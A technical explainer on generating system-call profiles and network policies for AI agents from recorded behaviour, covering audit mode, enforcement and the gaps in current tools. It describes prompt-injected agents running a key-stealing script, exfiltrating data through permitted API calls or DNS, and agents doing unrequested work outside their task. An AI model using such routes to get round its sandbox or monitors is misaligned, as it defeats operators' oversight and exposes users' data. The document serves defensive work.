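# Generated system-call profiles and network policies for AI agents: from observation through audit mode to enforcement

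## What an AI agent asks of its machine, and what the two kinds of policy restrict

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop with tools. A user states a task, and the model chooses an action such as a shell command, reads the result and chooses the next action. On a Linux machine, those commands start ordinary programs. To open a file, start another program or reach the network, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Each request is a system call, or syscall. An operator can confine an agent with a seccomp profile, which restricts the syscalls its programs may make, and a network policy, which restricts the destinations they may connect to. Both are usually allowlists, which permit only what they list. Few people can write such a list for an agent in advance, so operators often use a tool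 to generate it from a record of what the agent has done.

A coding agent might run in a container on Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers over a group of machines and manages them. For each task, the agent clones a repository from a code host, installs the packages the repository lists, and runs the tests, and on most days it does nothing else. Very occasionally, a test crashes and the logs don't explain why, so the agent attaches a debugger, which relies on the ptrace syscall. Just as rarely, a package depends on a host that the agent has never contacted before. Attaching the debugger and contacting the new host are rare legitimate actions, which tasks need so seldom that a week of observation may miss them, in which case a policy generated from that week would block both.

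### Syscalls, containers and the shared kernel

When a program opens a file on a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine, a library function puts the system call's number into one processor register and its arguments into up to six others. A special instruction then switches the processor into its privileged mode and jumps into the kernel, which looks up the number in a table and runs the matching handler. *Seccomp-BPF*, on rahalkar.dev, shows that a seccomp filter runs after the jump and before the handler, so a call it refuses never executes.

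A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it what looks like a machine of its own. The US standards institute NIST classes containers as a form of operating system virtualization in its *Application Container Security Guide*. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, and a single vulnerability in that kernel is enough for a program to escape, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out in arguing for stronger isolation of agents that run generated code. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the hardware isolates its memory from the host's.

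In 2026, a flaw called Copy Fail let an unprivileged program open an obscure kind of socket, one that gives access to the kernel's cryptographic functions, and use it to overwrite four bytes at a time in the kernel's in-memory copy of a file. *Security Advisory 2026-005* (2026), from CERT-EU, the team that handles computer security for EU institutions, lists every mainstream Linux distribution with a kernel built since 2017 as affected. Containers share those in-memory copies, and Docker (2026), which makes widely used container software, warned that the host and every other container that mapped the same file would get the altered version. The coding agent has no use for that kind of socket, so blocking it would not have interfered with the agent's work.

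Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its task requires, but practice varies widely. Docker's default profile disables around 44 of more than 300 syscalls, a deliberately mild restriction that lets most software run unchanged. It allows ptrace on kernels from version 4.8 onward; on older kernels, a tracing program could change a syscall after the filter had approved it. Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp* includes a much stricter profile, which allows a very small web server 54 syscalls and refuses all others. Kubernetes applies no filter unless the operator requests a profile or turns on a default for the machine.

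### What a seccomp filter can check

According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, a filter receives only the syscall number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six 64-bit arguments. Some arguments are values that the filter can check directly, such as the first argument of `socket`, the call that creates an endpoint for communication, which is an integer that stands for the type of network. Other arguments are pointers, which give only the address of the content in the program's memory. A filter cannot follow a pointer to read that content. Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* presents this restriction as a protection, because a hostile program could otherwise swap the content after the filter checked it but before it was used.

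Because a seccomp filter cannot follow pointers, it cannot restrict connections by destination. A program opens a connection with `connect`, which takes a socket number, a pointer to the destination address, and the length of that address. A profile can forbid `connect` altogether, or forbid the program to create internet sockets. But the coding agent has to reach its code host, and a profile that allows that connection also allows connections to any other server. The same limit applies to files. `openat` takes the file's path by pointer, so the filter cannot distinguish a source file from a private key.

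Docker ran into this limit when it tried to block Copy Fail. The dangerous socket belongs to the AF_ALG address family. `socket` takes the family as an integer in its first argument, so Docker Engine 29.4.2 could refuse the value for AF_ALG. Linux also has an older syscall, `socketcall`, which bundles the socket operations and passes their arguments in an array behind a pointer. Seccomp filters cannot read that array, so Docker refused `socketcall` entirely, assuming that only old programs still used it. This broke networking for a large number of 32-bit programs. Version 29.4.3 allowed the call again and moved the check to AppArmor and SELinux, two security modules that act inside the kernel when it creates the socket. CERT-EU had overestimated the protection when it advised that a seccomp block on AF_ALG would prevent exploitation even on unpatched kernels. As Docker explained a month later,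 a 64-bit program can switch into a 32-bit mode and reach the socket through `socketcall`.

So the agent also needs a network policy, enforced by something that can read the destination. In one design, a seccomp filter passes the call to a supervisor, a separate trusted process. The supervisor in *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a sandbox for agent-run code, copies the destination out of the program's memory, checks the copy against a list, and opens the connection on the program's behalf. Because it uses the copy, a later change to the original memory has no effect. Other designs check traffic after it has left the program, at the container's network interface or at a proxy.

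A list of allowed destinations is also coarse. Wang and Zheng observe that an attacker's endpoint can share an IP address and port with a service that the agent legitimately calls, so some network policies also check the host name, method and path of each web request. An agent with a network policy still needs a seccomp profile. The network policy limits where a hostile program can send what it has read, while the profile mainly limits how much of the kernel the program can attack. Copy Fail, for example, needed no network connection, only a syscall that the kernel handled badly.

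### Why an agent is harder to profile than a web server

Hirschberg (2026), a co-founder of ARMO, which sells security software for Kubernetes, contrasts agents with web servers in *AI Agent Sandboxing & Progressive Enforcement*. On this account, a web server listens on port 443 and talks to a database, and an engineer can write its policy from that description, whereas an agent's destinations depend on what people ask it. The contrast is slightly overstated, because a web server's system calls can also be hard to list completely. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the calls logged for its own tiny example are unlikely to be all the calls that the program uses. But the server is a fixed program, so someone who wants a complete list can run it again or read its code.

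Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a security policy traditionally comes from a developer or from analysis of the program. They note that neither source is available for an agent, because it combines many programs on the fly in response to a request in ordinary language. The right policy also changes with the request. An agent needs write permission to comment on an issue in a code tracker, but if the user next asks for a summary of the issue, read permission is enough.

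Seccomp makes this worse because every program that a confined process starts inherits its filter. For the coding agent, those programs are the shell, git, the package installer, any scripts the packages bring with them, and the test suite. One profile has to cover them all, so each can make the syscalls that any of the others needs. A network policy that covers the whole container has the same problem. Wang and Zheng give the example of a package installation that needs the network, followed by a test run that should not have it. A fixed policy has to allow network access for the installation, so the tests have it too.

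Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, tested how much agents' behaviour varies between runs. They gave 77 tasks to agents built on three recent models, ran each task three times, and recorded syscalls and network traffic from outside the agent. They then reduced each run to the commands it executed, the files it used and the hosts it contacted. In 92.2% of comparisons, repeated runs of one task resembled each other more than sets that included a run of a different task. This is fairly encouraging for learning a policy from observation, since behaviour follows the task and is far from random. It also means that a behavioural baseline, the record of what the agent did during the observation period, describes that period's tasks and may fit later ones poorly. The comparison covered commands, files and hosts, so it bears more directly on network policies than on lists of syscalls.

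One run in the same study shows how an agent comes to contact a new destination. The agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. It looked up the titles in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications, and got only approximate matches for three of them, so it tried Bing and DuckDuckGo, although nobody had asked for a web search. If Crossref had answered clearly, the agent might never have contacted either search engine. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the same prompt can also produce different output each time, because the model samples its answers at random. An operator who replaces the model changes the behaviour on which the whole record is based. Such a change in normal behaviour after the baseline is complete is called drift.

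Agents also do things that aren't part of their job. Bühler and colleagues found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of cases among the tasks whose three runs all passed their tests. The agent's own log may not show this activity. If the agent runs a script that reads a directory of keys and uploads them, the log contains the command that ran the script, but not the files it read or the host it contacted. This is the main reason to record syscalls and connections. That recording will be more complete, but it will also include the irrelevant activity.

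The agent may also read hostile instructions. In a prompt injection, someone places them in a file, web page or tool output, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. For the coding agent, a comment in a cloned repository could be enough. But agents also get useful work done by following instructions they find along the way. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that reads an issue, learns that it depends on another, and properly reads that one too. They distinguish this from an attack by where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Neither fact appears in a syscall or a network address. If the agent follows a line in a repository's setup notes and downloads a file from an unfamiliar host, the connection looks the same whether the project's maintainer or an intruder wrote the line.

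*ClawLess* (2026), a security model for agents, assumes that every agent will eventually be lured into acting maliciously. That prediction is unproven, but it is a sensible design assumption because it leads designers to rely on controls that the agent cannot bypass by persuasion. Even so, a network allowlist restricts only where a hijacked agent can send data, not what it sends. Hirschberg, for example, describes an injected agent that sends data out through an API call that the network policy explicitly permits.

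### From observation to enforcement

The usual rollout has four steps. The operator first records the agent's syscalls and connections while it works, which gives the baseline. A tool then generates a policy from the baseline. Next, the operator runs the policy in audit mode, which logs violations without blocking them. Each log entry is a would-be denial, an action that enforcement would have blocked. Some will be false positives, actions the agent needed for its legitimate task, and the operator corrects the policy to allow them. The last step is graduation, the decision to switch from logging to blocking. Some operators instead deny by default from the first run.

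ARMO published its own version, called progressive enforcement, in March 2026. It has four stages, which Hirschberg fits into 30 days. In discovery (days 1 to 7), a security team finds out which agents are running. Observation takes days 8 to 14. Selective enforcement (days 15 to 21) begins with the agents that carry the highest risk. The remaining days go to full least privilege, in which every agent works within limits drawn from its own record. During this time, the team extends enforcement to the other agents and starts monitoring for drift. The plan has no separate audit stage. Alert-only operation, which is the same as audit mode, takes place in the third week, when most agents only trigger alerts and a few are already subject to blocking.

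The timetable is a vendor's rule of thumb. Hirschberg estimates that most teams need 7 to 14 days to get a usable profile, and expects agents with varied work to take longer, yet the plan allows one week. The coding agent would probably spend that week cloning, installing and testing. Its profile would then omit ptrace, which makes it stricter on that point than Docker's default on a current kernel. If the agent first needed a debugger after a crash in week six, no one would have seen a would-be denial for ptrace beforehand, and the agent would get a permission error halfway through a legitimate task.

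## How a system-call profile is generated from observed behaviour

To generate a seccomp profile from observation, a tool records the syscalls that the agent's programs make, discards those of other processes on the machine, combines several runs, and writes the resulting list of syscall names to a file. The idea is older than containers, and Systrace, which Niels Provos described in 2003, could draft a policy from a training run and check a program's syscalls against it. Later, BOXMATE ran automatic tests on Android apps, noted which resources they used, and blocked the rest. Wan, Lo and colleagues (2017) applied this method, which they call sandbox mining, to containers in *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers*.

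### Recording outside the agent

An agent's own log shows only the command that ran a script, so recording has to happen at the system level. To test this, Bühler and colleagues added a line to the guidance files for their bibliography task that told the agent to run a key-stealing script. The script also performed the check that the task expected, so the agent's log shows one tool call that ended normally. The system log shows `execve` starting the script, `openat` opening a private key, and `connect` reaching an outside server. Harmless steps can also do more than the agent's log shows. In one ordinary run, a single step of inline code connected to Crossref 35 times to look up seven titles. AgentSpy, the tool they built, catches both cases because every program has to go through the kernel to open files or connect to a server.

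The simplest recorder on Linux is strace. It attaches to a program through ptrace, as a debugger does, and stops the program at each syscall to note the name, arguments and result, which slows the program down. Linux allows a process only one tracer at a time, so if the coding agent tried to attach its debugger to a test that strace was already following, the attempt would fail. The record would contain the ptrace call but none of the syscalls the debugger would have made next.

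The Linux audit system runs inside the kernel and logs each syscall that matches a set of rules. Bühler and colleagues used it with rules limited to the agent's user account and process tree. They left out frequent calls that name no file, host or program, such as those that manage memory, handle signals or read the clock. This keeps the log manageable for a study of behaviour, but the log alone is not enough to build a profile, because an allowlist without the memory-management calls would stop almost any program as it started.

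A third method uses eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel and have them run whenever a chosen event occurs. An eBPF recorder can mark each syscall number the first time a container uses it instead of logging every call. This greatly reduces logging, since the eight containers that Wan and colleagues tested made about 5.34 million syscalls between them. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured an average slowdown of 2.9% when their eBPF recorder, *AgentSight*, followed a coding agent through three tasks, but AgentSight watches only selected calls, so its log has the same gap as AgentSpy's. Kang, Marin and colleagues (2025) built *BEACON*, a profile generator that records all syscalls. Its recorder reduced the throughput of two web servers and two databases by 5.6% on average.

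Recorders can also lose events. In the notes to the code of *Confine*, another profile generator, Ghavamnia (2020) reports that older versions of Sysdig, a common recording tool, appear to lose events. The code includes a test that launches the same container repeatedly and checks whether the recorder finds the same number of programs each time. A lost event does no harm if the same syscall is recorded at another point, so the calls most at risk are those that the agent makes only once.

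### Whose calls they are

The kernel handles system calls from every process on the machine, so the recorder has to pick out the agent's. AgentSight follows each process that the agent starts, then each process that those start, and ignores everything else. BEACON identifies a container by its namespaces, the separate views of the system that the kernel gives it. BEACON therefore also records system calls made by anyone who enters the container from outside. In Wan and colleagues' test of the Redis database, merely connecting to the container with `docker exec` added system calls to the list. An administrator who opens a shell to check on the coding agent could widen its profile in the same way.

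BEACON starts counting at the call that installs a seccomp filter, because no filter applies to earlier calls. Some of the later calls still come from the container software. Wan and colleagues recorded Docker's hello-world container, which prints one message and stops, and found 24 syscalls. Docker's start-up process accounted for 22 of them, and the program itself added only `write` and `exit`. The profile has to allow all 24, or the container won't start.

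These start-up calls stay allowed after the program has started. Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* that a standard seccomp filter keeps no state between calls, so it can't allow the `exec` that launches the program and then refuse later ones. A database that never starts another program is therefore left with access to a dangerous call it no longer needs. This matters less for the coding agent, which regularly starts other programs.

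The operator must also decide which part of the job to record. Bühler and colleagues start recording after installing a task's dependencies. The coding agent installs packages as part of its task, so a profile generated from a recording that starts after installation might block the installer.

### Merging runs and writing the file

Suppose an operator records four runs of the coding agent. In each run, the agent clones a repository, installs its packages and runs its tests, and these steps share a core of 120 syscalls. The figures are invented, but the calls outside this core are realistic.

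| Run | What was different | Syscalls beyond the core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | None |
| 2 | The tests started a local web server | `listen`, `accept4` |
| 3 | The test runner watched files for changes | `inotify_init1`, `inotify_add_watch` |
| 4 | A test crashed and the agent attached a debugger | `ptrace` |

A profile that allows every syscall used in at least one of the four runs has 125 entries, and all four runs would succeed under it. A profile that allows only the syscalls used in all four has 120 entries, and runs 2, 3 and 4 would fail under it. Further runs can only add syscalls to the first profile and remove them from the second, so the second gets worse with more observation.

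The strict rule's one advantage is that a single odd run can't add anything to the profile, whereas under the loose rule one malicious run is enough to get its behaviour permitted. A sensible compromise is to start from the loose list and have someone review the calls that only a few runs made. The record should keep the name of the program behind each call, because a reviewer can judge "ptrace, from the debugger, in run 4" fairly quickly but can do little with "ptrace" alone.

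Runs of the same agent can differ in the tools they use. In three runs of the bibliography task, Bühler and colleagues found that one used the download tool curl 32 times and the other two never used it, although all three passed their tests. A list of commands common to all runs would leave curl out. A list of common system calls would probably still cover most of what curl needs, because curl opens connections with much the same calls as the Python programs that all three runs used.

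The last step is mechanical. Wan and colleagues' script turned each recorded name into an entry in a JSON file, the format that Docker reads. A shortened profile looks like this:

```json
{
  "defaultAction": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO",
  "architectures": ["SCMP_ARCH_X86_64"],
  "syscalls": [
    {
      "names": ["openat", "read", "write", "socket", "connect"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW"
    }
  ]
}
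```

The default action makes any call outside the list return an error to the program.

Wan et al. and Kang et al. both generate profiles from system-call names alone. Kang et al. omit arguments because values such as process identifiers change between runs. That is reasonable for most arguments, but a names-only profile that allows `socket` would have left the coding agent exposed to Copy Fail. If the generator had also recorded which address families the agent used, the profile could have blocked the AF_ALG sockets that Copy Fail relies on, without further observation.

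### What current tools record

The Security Profiles Operator, an add-on for Kubernetes, records the syscalls of chosen containers through eBPF or from the kernel's logs and writes a seccomp profile from them. It can also merge the profiles of several copies of one container. Inspektor Gadget, a collection of eBPF tools, can also record a container's syscalls and produce a profile. Kang and colleagues also name Sysdig and Podman, an alternative to Docker, as tools that profile syscalls.

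GreyhavenHQ's *Greywall*, a sandbox for command-line agents, has a learning mode that covers only files. On Linux it runs the agent under strace, records which files the agent touches, and writes a template that it loads on the next run. Its seccomp filter doesn't depend on what it learned. According to wshoffner.dev's *The Blackwall Between Your AI Agent and Your Filesystem*, the filter blocks more than 30 dangerous syscalls, including ptrace, and Greywall runs without it if the kernel lacks seccomp. A debugger that needs ptrace would therefore fail under the filter, even if the operator had run debugging sessions in learning mode.

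### Untried paths and unused permissions

Recording a running program is a form of dynamic analysis, and it captures only what the program does during the recording. That seemed to be enough for the servers that Wan and colleagues tested. Their eight containers used between 66 and 105 syscalls, far fewer than Docker's default allows, and the lists stopped growing within two minutes. The team then ran 30 typical use cases under the generated profiles without triggering a denial. However, these use cases were similar to the tests used to generate the profiles. All nine for Redis repeated commands that the recording had covered, and the two for the web server Nginx fetched existing pages and a missing one.

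Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues looked for system calls in Nginx that such a recording would miss. When caching is on, Nginx uses `unlink` to delete old files, but only once the cache is full. A longer recording would capture this call only if clients requested enough new files to fill the cache. Nginx uses `lstat` only to list a directory, which normally happens when a visitor types the directory's address by hand. It uses `getsockopt` and `getsockname` only when an administrator replaces the program with a newer version without dropping connections. A profile generated from an ordinary week of use could block all of these legitimate calls.

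Static analysis avoids this by examining the code. Ghavamnia and colleagues' Confine watches a container for 30 seconds, but only to list the programs that start. It finds the libraries those programs load and the functions they import from the C library, through which most Linux programs make their syscalls. It then uses a map built in advance, showing which syscalls each function can reach, to list those the programs might need. It also searches the machine code for syscalls that bypass the C library. Confine puts all other known syscalls on a blocklist, so a syscall added by a later kernel would get through.

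Confine blocked at least 145 of 326 syscalls for about half of 150 public images, and at least 100 for the rest. All but four images still ran properly. Three of the failures were Go programs whose source Confine couldn't analyse, and the fourth was a Java program that reached the operating system by an unusual route. To achieve this reliability, Confine permits many syscalls. It allowed Nginx 160, more than twice the 76 that Wan and colleagues had recorded.

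Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Seccomp Profiling with LLM Assistance for Container Security*, repeated the comparison with far more tests. A language model wrote between 5,179 and 114,718 test programs for each of five servers, using official documentation and questions from programmers. The tests triggered 48 to 93 syscalls per server, while Confine allowed 148 to 249. For Nginx, more than 20,000 tests found 76 syscalls, the same number as in 2017. The two lists may differ because the software has changed, but the matching count suggests that a server's common calls appear early.

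Confine had also missed one or two calls per server that these tests triggered. This contradicts Ghavamnia and colleagues' claim that static analysis is guaranteed to include every call a program needs. Ahn and colleagues point to functions that a program selects only while it runs, which are hard to trace in advance. They counted 608 places in the standard C library where this happens. According to Kang and colleagues, *Prof-gen* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2021), a study of allowlist generation for containers, found that Confine also has difficulty with programs that make syscalls without using the C library.

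Static analysis requires knowing in advance which programs to analyse, but an agent chooses them as it works. Confine analyses only programs that start in the first 30 seconds and any that the operator lists by hand. For a Python program, it analyses the Python interpreter and its libraries, so the resulting profile covers whatever the interpreter could do for any script.

Static analysis could still help with the part of the agent's toolkit that stays the same. If the operator adds the debugger to Confine's list, the analysis should find that it uses ptrace, even if no recorded run crashed. Another technique is fuzzing, which feeds a program many varied inputs to reach unusual code paths. Gelderie, Barth and colleagues use it in *Seccomp Filters from Fuzzing* to generate filters for command-line tools, varying the tools' option flags as well as their input. Neither method can cover packages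 the agent has not yet downloaded.

Ahn and colleagues propose combining the two approaches in a profile that allows every call either method finds. A monitor would raise an alert if the program repeatedly used a call known only from static analysis. They accept a larger attack surface because they consider a crashed application worse.

### BEACON's varied environments

Kang and colleagues rely only on recording but try to make the recorded runs more varied, because a container's syscalls depend on how it is launched and what work it receives. For example, if Docker starts Redis with an option that adds a small process to clean up finished ones, the container also needs `setpgid` and `rt_sigtimedwait`. Ordinary reads and writes make Redis save data to disk, which requires `fsync`, `fdatasync` and `fadvise64`. Large batches of writes add `writev`, `shutdown` and `sync_file_range`. An idle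 Redis launched without the option would make none of these eight calls.

In an example from Kang and colleagues, Nginx needs a capability to listen on port 80 when it is launched with the option to share the host's network. Capabilities are the separate privileges into which Linux divides the root account's power. BEACON records them along with syscalls, and Kang and colleagues count both as system events.

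BEACON varies Docker's launch options and sends each container different workloads from a benchmark for databases and web servers. Some options accept billions of values, so it samples them. It picks a value at random, runs the container, and counts the system events it hasn't seen before. On trial *i*, it takes a bigger step to the next value if there are fewer than 5e^(−0.03*i*) new events, and a smaller one if there are at least 10e^(−0.03*i*). It occasionally jumps to a new random value to avoid staying in one region.

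It also avoids running every combination of settings by assuming that two settings used together produce the union of the events recorded for each separately. Kang and colleagues checked this on 384 combinations of image and settings. The union was exactly right in 62.5% of cases and contained one syscall too many in the rest. That is a good result for servers, but an agent's behaviour can depend on a combination of circumstances. The coding agent needs its debugger only when there is a crash and the logs are unhelpful, so testing either condition alone would not reveal that it needs ptrace.

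Across 15 images, varied launch options revealed about 11% more syscalls than a plain run, and across 15 images tested with workloads the increase was 22%. The paper's headline figure of 16.5% matches the mean of the two. However, Kang and colleagues selected these images from larger sets for clarity of presentation. Of all 167 images tested with options, 51% showed an increase of at least 5%, as did 39% of all 71 tested with workloads. The typical increase was therefore much smaller than 16.5%, though some images had large increases.

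BEACON then has to decide which events to allow. It includes those that occurred in every environment and excludes those that never occurred. For the remainder it uses two scores, for which the operator sets targets:

- The functionality score is the share of recorded environments in which the container would have everything it used. If *X* is the set of environments, *E*(*x*) the events recorded in environment *x*, and *P* the policy, the score is the number of environments for which *E*(*x*) ⊆ *P*, divided by the number in *X*.
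- The security score is 1 − *m*/10, where *m* is the highest severity, on the standard scale from 0 to 10, of any known kernel vulnerability linked to an event in the policy.

The functionality score measures how often the agent needed a call, but not how much the task depended on it. In the four-run example, the loose profile scores 1, the strict one scores 0.25, and removing only ptrace gives 0.75. If the operator had recorded 200 runs and only one had used the debugger, removing ptrace would leave a score of 0.995. An operator with a target of 0.99 would accept that score and lose the debugger.

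The security score's weakness is that it considers only the worst vulnerability, so removing ptrace does not change the score if a call in the common core is linked to an equally severe vulnerability. In tests on 19 images, stricter targets always produced shorter allowlists, so the operator can control the length of the list. It is harder to tell from the score how much each removal improves safety.

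Kang and colleagues also compared BEACON's policies with Confine's on 71 images and 45 known vulnerabilities, two of which appear twice in their table. They counted an image as protected if its policy withheld something the attack needed. On average, BEACON protected 87% of images and Confine 60%, although the paper elsewhere gives 85.3% and 58.6%. The paper presents this as showing that BEACON outperforms static methods in general, but Confine was the only static method in this test. Nearly half of the difference comes from six vulnerabilities that also require a capability to exploit. BEACON can withhold capabilities, but Confine doesn't manage them. An operator could get much of that benefit by removing unneeded capabilities by hand.

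The same table shows that BEACON protected all 71 images from the vulnerabilities that depend on ptrace, because none of these servers used it. A coding agent with permission to debug would remain exposed to those vulnerabilities on an unpatched kernel.

### Why an agent is closer to the images BEACON leaves out

Kang and colleagues exclude operating-system images such as Ubuntu and language images such as Python because they consider it infeasible to reduce the attack surface of either. They see these images as foundations on which people build other images for particular services. The exclusion isn't quite consistent, since their survey of 167 images includes 17 operating systems, but their workload tests used servers.

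The coding agent's container looks much more like one of these foundations than like Redis. It has a shell, an installer and a language interpreter, and a model that can combine them in ways nobody planned. Wan and colleagues met the same problem on a smaller scale with a bare Python container. It could use any syscall, so they judged that mining it would be useless, and they installed Django, a web framework, and recorded that instead.

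A coding agent's job may narrow the system calls its container needs, as Django did for Python, but probably by less. Cloning, installing and testing are a recognisable workload, and Kang and colleagues say their method can also use scripted commands, test suites or replayed traffic, though they didn't evaluate it on agents. A website mostly runs the same code from one day to the next, whereas each new repository has a test suite that the agent has never run. The agent's profile would probably allow far more calls than the one for Redis and improve less on Docker's default, which already blocks many of the calls that no development tool needs. It would also be more likely to block a legitimate call.

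Varying the environment still applies here, even if the percentages don't. The operator can record the agent working on repositories chosen to differ in language, package installation and test behaviour, rather than on whatever work arrives in a given week. If one of them contains a test that crashes without a useful log, the agent has a reason to attach its debugger during recording, and ptrace can enter the baseline before a real task needs it.

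## How a network policy is generated from observed connections

To generate a network policy, a tool records the agent's connections, reduces each one to a destination, and writes rules that permit those destinations. Reducing a connection to a destination takes more judgement than the equivalent step for a seccomp profile. Two runs that both call `openat` produce the same profile entry, but a connection can be described in several ways. When the coding agent clones a repository, the tool could record an address, the host `github.com`, git contacting that host, or a request to read one particular repository, and each choice gives a different rule. More specific rules require the tool to record more, and ordinary changes break them more easily.

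Two current generators differ in what their rules can restrict. Harden-Runner, from the security company StepSecurity, monitors jobs on GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code. It writes rules for hosts and ports. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, can also restrict which program connects and what it requests.

### Address ranges

Every internet connection has a destination address and port, so these are the easiest details to record. A rule can permit a single address or a range, such as `10.0.0.0/24`, which covers 256 addresses.

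Standard Kubernetes policies work at this level. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a rule can select an address range and ports. For traffic inside the cluster, it can also use labels to select pods, which are small groups of containers that Kubernetes runs together. Rules can only add permissions. Once any policy covers a pod's outgoing traffic, the pod can open only connections that a policy allows or that go to its own machine. Standard policies cannot log accepted or blocked connections, so a generator needs a separate recorder.

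Address rules work well for an internal database with a fixed address but badly for the public services the coding agent uses. A large web service may change its addresses at any time, and the recorded list then blocks legitimate traffic even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Allowing a wider range of addresses covers more of those changes but also permits connections to other companies' servers. Wang and Zheng observed that even a rule for a single address can let in an attacker who shares it.

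A policy that denies all outgoing traffic also blocks DNS, the system that translates host names into addresses. The Kubernetes documentation therefore tells operators to add a rule allowing traffic to the cluster's DNS service. This rule opens a small channel for leaking data, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up. In blocking mode, Harden-Runner also filters DNS lookups to close this channel.

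### Domain names and wildcards

A rule for `github.com:443` stays correct when GitHub changes its IP addresses. But packets are sent to addresses, so the recorder has to record the DNS lookup and match it to the connection that follows. Enforcement also has to match domain names to addresses. Cilium, a widely used network plugin for Kubernetes, sends lookups through a DNS proxy. Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies* explains that the proxy collects the addresses in the answers and uses them to fill in the domain rules. Cilium still checks the address in the end, so another site at the same address may remain reachable.

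Standard Kubernetes policies have no field for a domain name. *NPEP-285*, a Kubernetes design proposal, acknowledges that a team limited to those policies cannot reproduce a domain rule. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* describes an extension that accepts exact domain names and patterns. *NPEP-133* proposes adding domain names to ClusterNetworkPolicy, a separate policy type for cluster administrators that was still in alpha in June 2026.

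The other option is a forward proxy, which receives the host name from the program and makes the connection itself. This works only if the agent has no other way to connect to the internet. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, published an example in July 2026. Firewall rules dropped all of an agent's outgoing traffic except what went through an NGINX proxy. The proxy recorded every request, and the author used the records to write rules. One configuration allowed only nginx.org and duckduckgo.com.

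Some services use many host names, and a wildcard can cover them in one rule. `*.data.mcr.microsoft.com:443` permits the regional hosts of Microsoft's container registry, all of which belong to Microsoft. `*.amazonaws.com` is far broader. StepSecurity's *How should I reduce the number of Harden-Runner anomalous endpoint alerts* suggests this pattern for silencing repeated alerts, but it would be a poor allow rule because Amazon's customers, including an attacker, can rent storage under that domain.

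OpenShell's rule format limits wildcards to the first part of the host name and rejects patterns such as `*.com`, according to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*. These restrictions would still allow `*.amazonaws.com`. Whether a wildcard is safe depends on who can obtain a name under the domain, which a connection log doesn't record.

### Programs

A rule can also restrict a connection to a particular program, so that git, for example, can reach the code host but the test suite cannot. According to OpenShell's *Sandbox Architecture*, the proxy looks up the process behind each connection in `/proc`, where Linux exposes information about running processes. The proxy also hashes the program's file on first use and refuses later connections if the file has changed. A tool that the agent upgrades partway through a task could therefore lose network access.

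The recorded program often differs from the one the operator expects. Git hands HTTPS transfers to a helper called `git-remote-http`. Python's package installer, pip, runs inside the Python interpreter, so a rule that lets `python3` reach the package index gives the same access to every Python script, including the tests. Program rules can separate git from pip, but they can't separate installing a Python package from testing it, which Wang and Zheng wanted to do.

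### Methods and paths

The most specific rules cover individual web requests. An HTTP request has a method, such as GET to read or POST to submit, and a path that identifies the requested resource. HTTPS encrypts both, so a recorder that captures only network packets can't read them.

To decrypt traffic, OpenShell creates its own certificate authority when the sandbox starts and sets environment variables that make common tools trust it. The proxy then presents its own certificate for the requested host, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. A program with a built-in list of trusted authorities would reject that certificate, and some servers require a client certificate, which the proxy can't supply. In either case, the operator can turn off decryption for the host, but then the rule can check only the program, host and port. The same limit applies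 to other protocols, such as SSH, which git can also use for cloning.

Cilium can check methods, paths and headers too, by sending the traffic through Cilium's proxy on each machine.

Harden-Runner reads HTTP methods and paths with eBPF, but only on Linux. Its network rules can't include them, because StepSecurity's *Policy Store* accepts only a host name, a wildcard or an IPv4 address, with a port. Instead, the tool uses them to recommend permissions for the token that GitHub issues to each job. In StepSecurity's *Monitor Outbound HTTPS Requests from GitHub Actions Runners*, it recommends read permission for repository contents when a request downloads source code, and write permission for issues when a job sends a POST to the issues API.

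### Harden-Runner's recommended policy

A typical GitHub Actions job fetches a repository, installs packages and runs tests, much like the coding agent. For each connection, Harden-Runner records the domain name, address, port, time and responsible process, then links the connection to a step of the job. It labels calls from GitHub's own infrastructure so a reviewer can tell them apart from the job's traffic.

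According to StepSecurity's *Harden-Runner*, the tool shows a recommended blocking policy after a run. The policy combines the outbound calls from that run and past runs of the same job, much like the loose rule in the four-run example. The user copies the policy into the job's configuration or a central store, then switches from audit mode to block mode.

Recording connections can reveal destinations that a vendor's documentation omits. Sharma (2025), writing for StepSecurity, reports that Harden-Runner detected Docker contacting a host that was missing from Docker's published allowlist. The call appeared in several customers' jobs, and Docker's documentation now includes the host.

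Users can also import destinations recorded for a whole repository or organisation. This makes it less likely that the policy will block a job, but an organisation-wide list gives each job access to every destination that any job has used. Such a list would let a coding agent reach a payment service because a billing agent had once called it.

Manually adding an observed connection to the list can block one that the policy previously allowed, because an exact entry replaces the wildcard for the host it names. For example, if a policy contains `*.googleapis.com:443` and a reviewer adds `imasdk.googleapis.com:80`, port 80 on that host starts working but port 443 stops working.

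### The GitHub Actions cache

GitHub Actions can cache downloaded packages so that the next run doesn't fetch them again. It stores the caches in Microsoft's Azure Blob storage, and the host differs between repositories. StepSecurity explains that this broke allowlist rules that named an exact host. A developer might record a job in a fork, a personal copy of a repository, and copy the observed cache host into the allowlist. The job would then need a different host when it ran in the main repository, and Harden-Runner would block the connection.

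Reusable workflows made this worse because many repositories can share one, and the cache host depends on which repository calls it. No single exact entry works for every repository, and more runs in one repository would not have helped.

A wildcard covering Azure Blob storage would have fixed the errors, but other Azure customers keep their storage under the same domain. In a discussion that Lightrun reposted, one user doubted that wildcards were the best answer and decided to stay in audit mode.

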